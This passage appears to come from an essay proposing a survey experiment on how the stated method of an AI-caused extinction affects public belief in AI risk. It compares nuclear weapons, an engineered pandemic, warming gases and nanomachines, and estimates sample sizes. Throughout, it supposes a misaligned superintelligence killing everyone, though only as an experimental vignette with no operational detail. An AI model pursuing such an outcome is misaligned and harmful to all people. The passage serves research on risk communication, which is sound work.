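Briefings for politicians are harder to judge. Axios reported that Senator Bernie Sanders was convening senators in September 2026 to hear about AI's "extraordinary dangers". As with mirror bacteria, support for a ban would be weak evidence of belief in the danger, and politicians may also support one because voters dislike AI. Organizers could learn more by asking for a private estimate before and after, as Kestin and Soares did, and again some months later.

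### An experiment that changes only the weapon

None of these surveys and experiments varied only how AI kills people while keeping the rest of the story the same. Field's study comes closest, because one group read about self-copying technologies while others read about AI. But the passages also differed in author, style and argument, and Field then asked participants about AI in general.

A better experiment would randomly assign people to read short accounts of the same misaligned superintelligence killing everyone for the same reason, but by different methods. The accounts should be equal in length and detail and use equally simple words, and one should name no method. Comparing responses to that account with responses to the others would show whether mentioning nanomachines lowers belief in the whole scenario, as leplen feared, or whether naming any method raises it, as YouGov's poll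 suggests.

A plague is both more familiar than nanomachines and better supported by evidence, so comparing only those two would not be enough. Researchers would need familiar extinction methods with weak evidence and strange ones with strong evidence. RAND's study of extinction includes an example of each.

| How the AI kills people | Familiar? | Could it kill everyone? |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | Probably not |
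| Engineered pandemic | Yes | Possibly |
| Industrial gases that overheat the planet | No | Yes, if released in large enough amounts |
| Self-replicating nanomachines | No | Specialists dispute whether anyone could build them |

If familiarity determines belief, people should find the first two methods more credible than the last two. If they respond to plausibility, they should rate the gases high and nuclear weapons low. The experiment would also need to measure familiarity directly, since some people will know a lot about nanotechnology and others will never have heard of it.

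People should say separately whether the AI could carry out the first step, whether everyone would then die, how likely the AI is to cause extinction by any method, and how absurd the story sounds. The first two answers would show whether listeners who find the plague believable distinguish a pandemic from extinction. Half of each group should give percentages and half odds, because the form of the question can change the answers so much.

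To separate the effect of absurdity from that of inferential distance, researchers could give half the readers an explanation of every step and the other half an equally long text on something else. If inferential distance is the problem, the explanation should raise belief in the nanomachine story more than in the plague story. A short test would show whether readers who still didn't believe the story had understood the explanation, and asking everyone again a month later would show whether any change had lasted.

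Such a study would have to be fairly large. If about half of readers find a story credible, detecting a difference of 10 percentage points between two stories takes about 390 people per group, assuming an 80% chance of success and the usual 5% threshold for significance. Detecting that an explanation raises belief in the nanomachine story by 10 points more than belief in the plague story takes about 780 people in each of four groups, because it means comparing two differences, each with its own random error. That is roughly 3,100 people altogether, only slightly more than The Argument polled in 2026.
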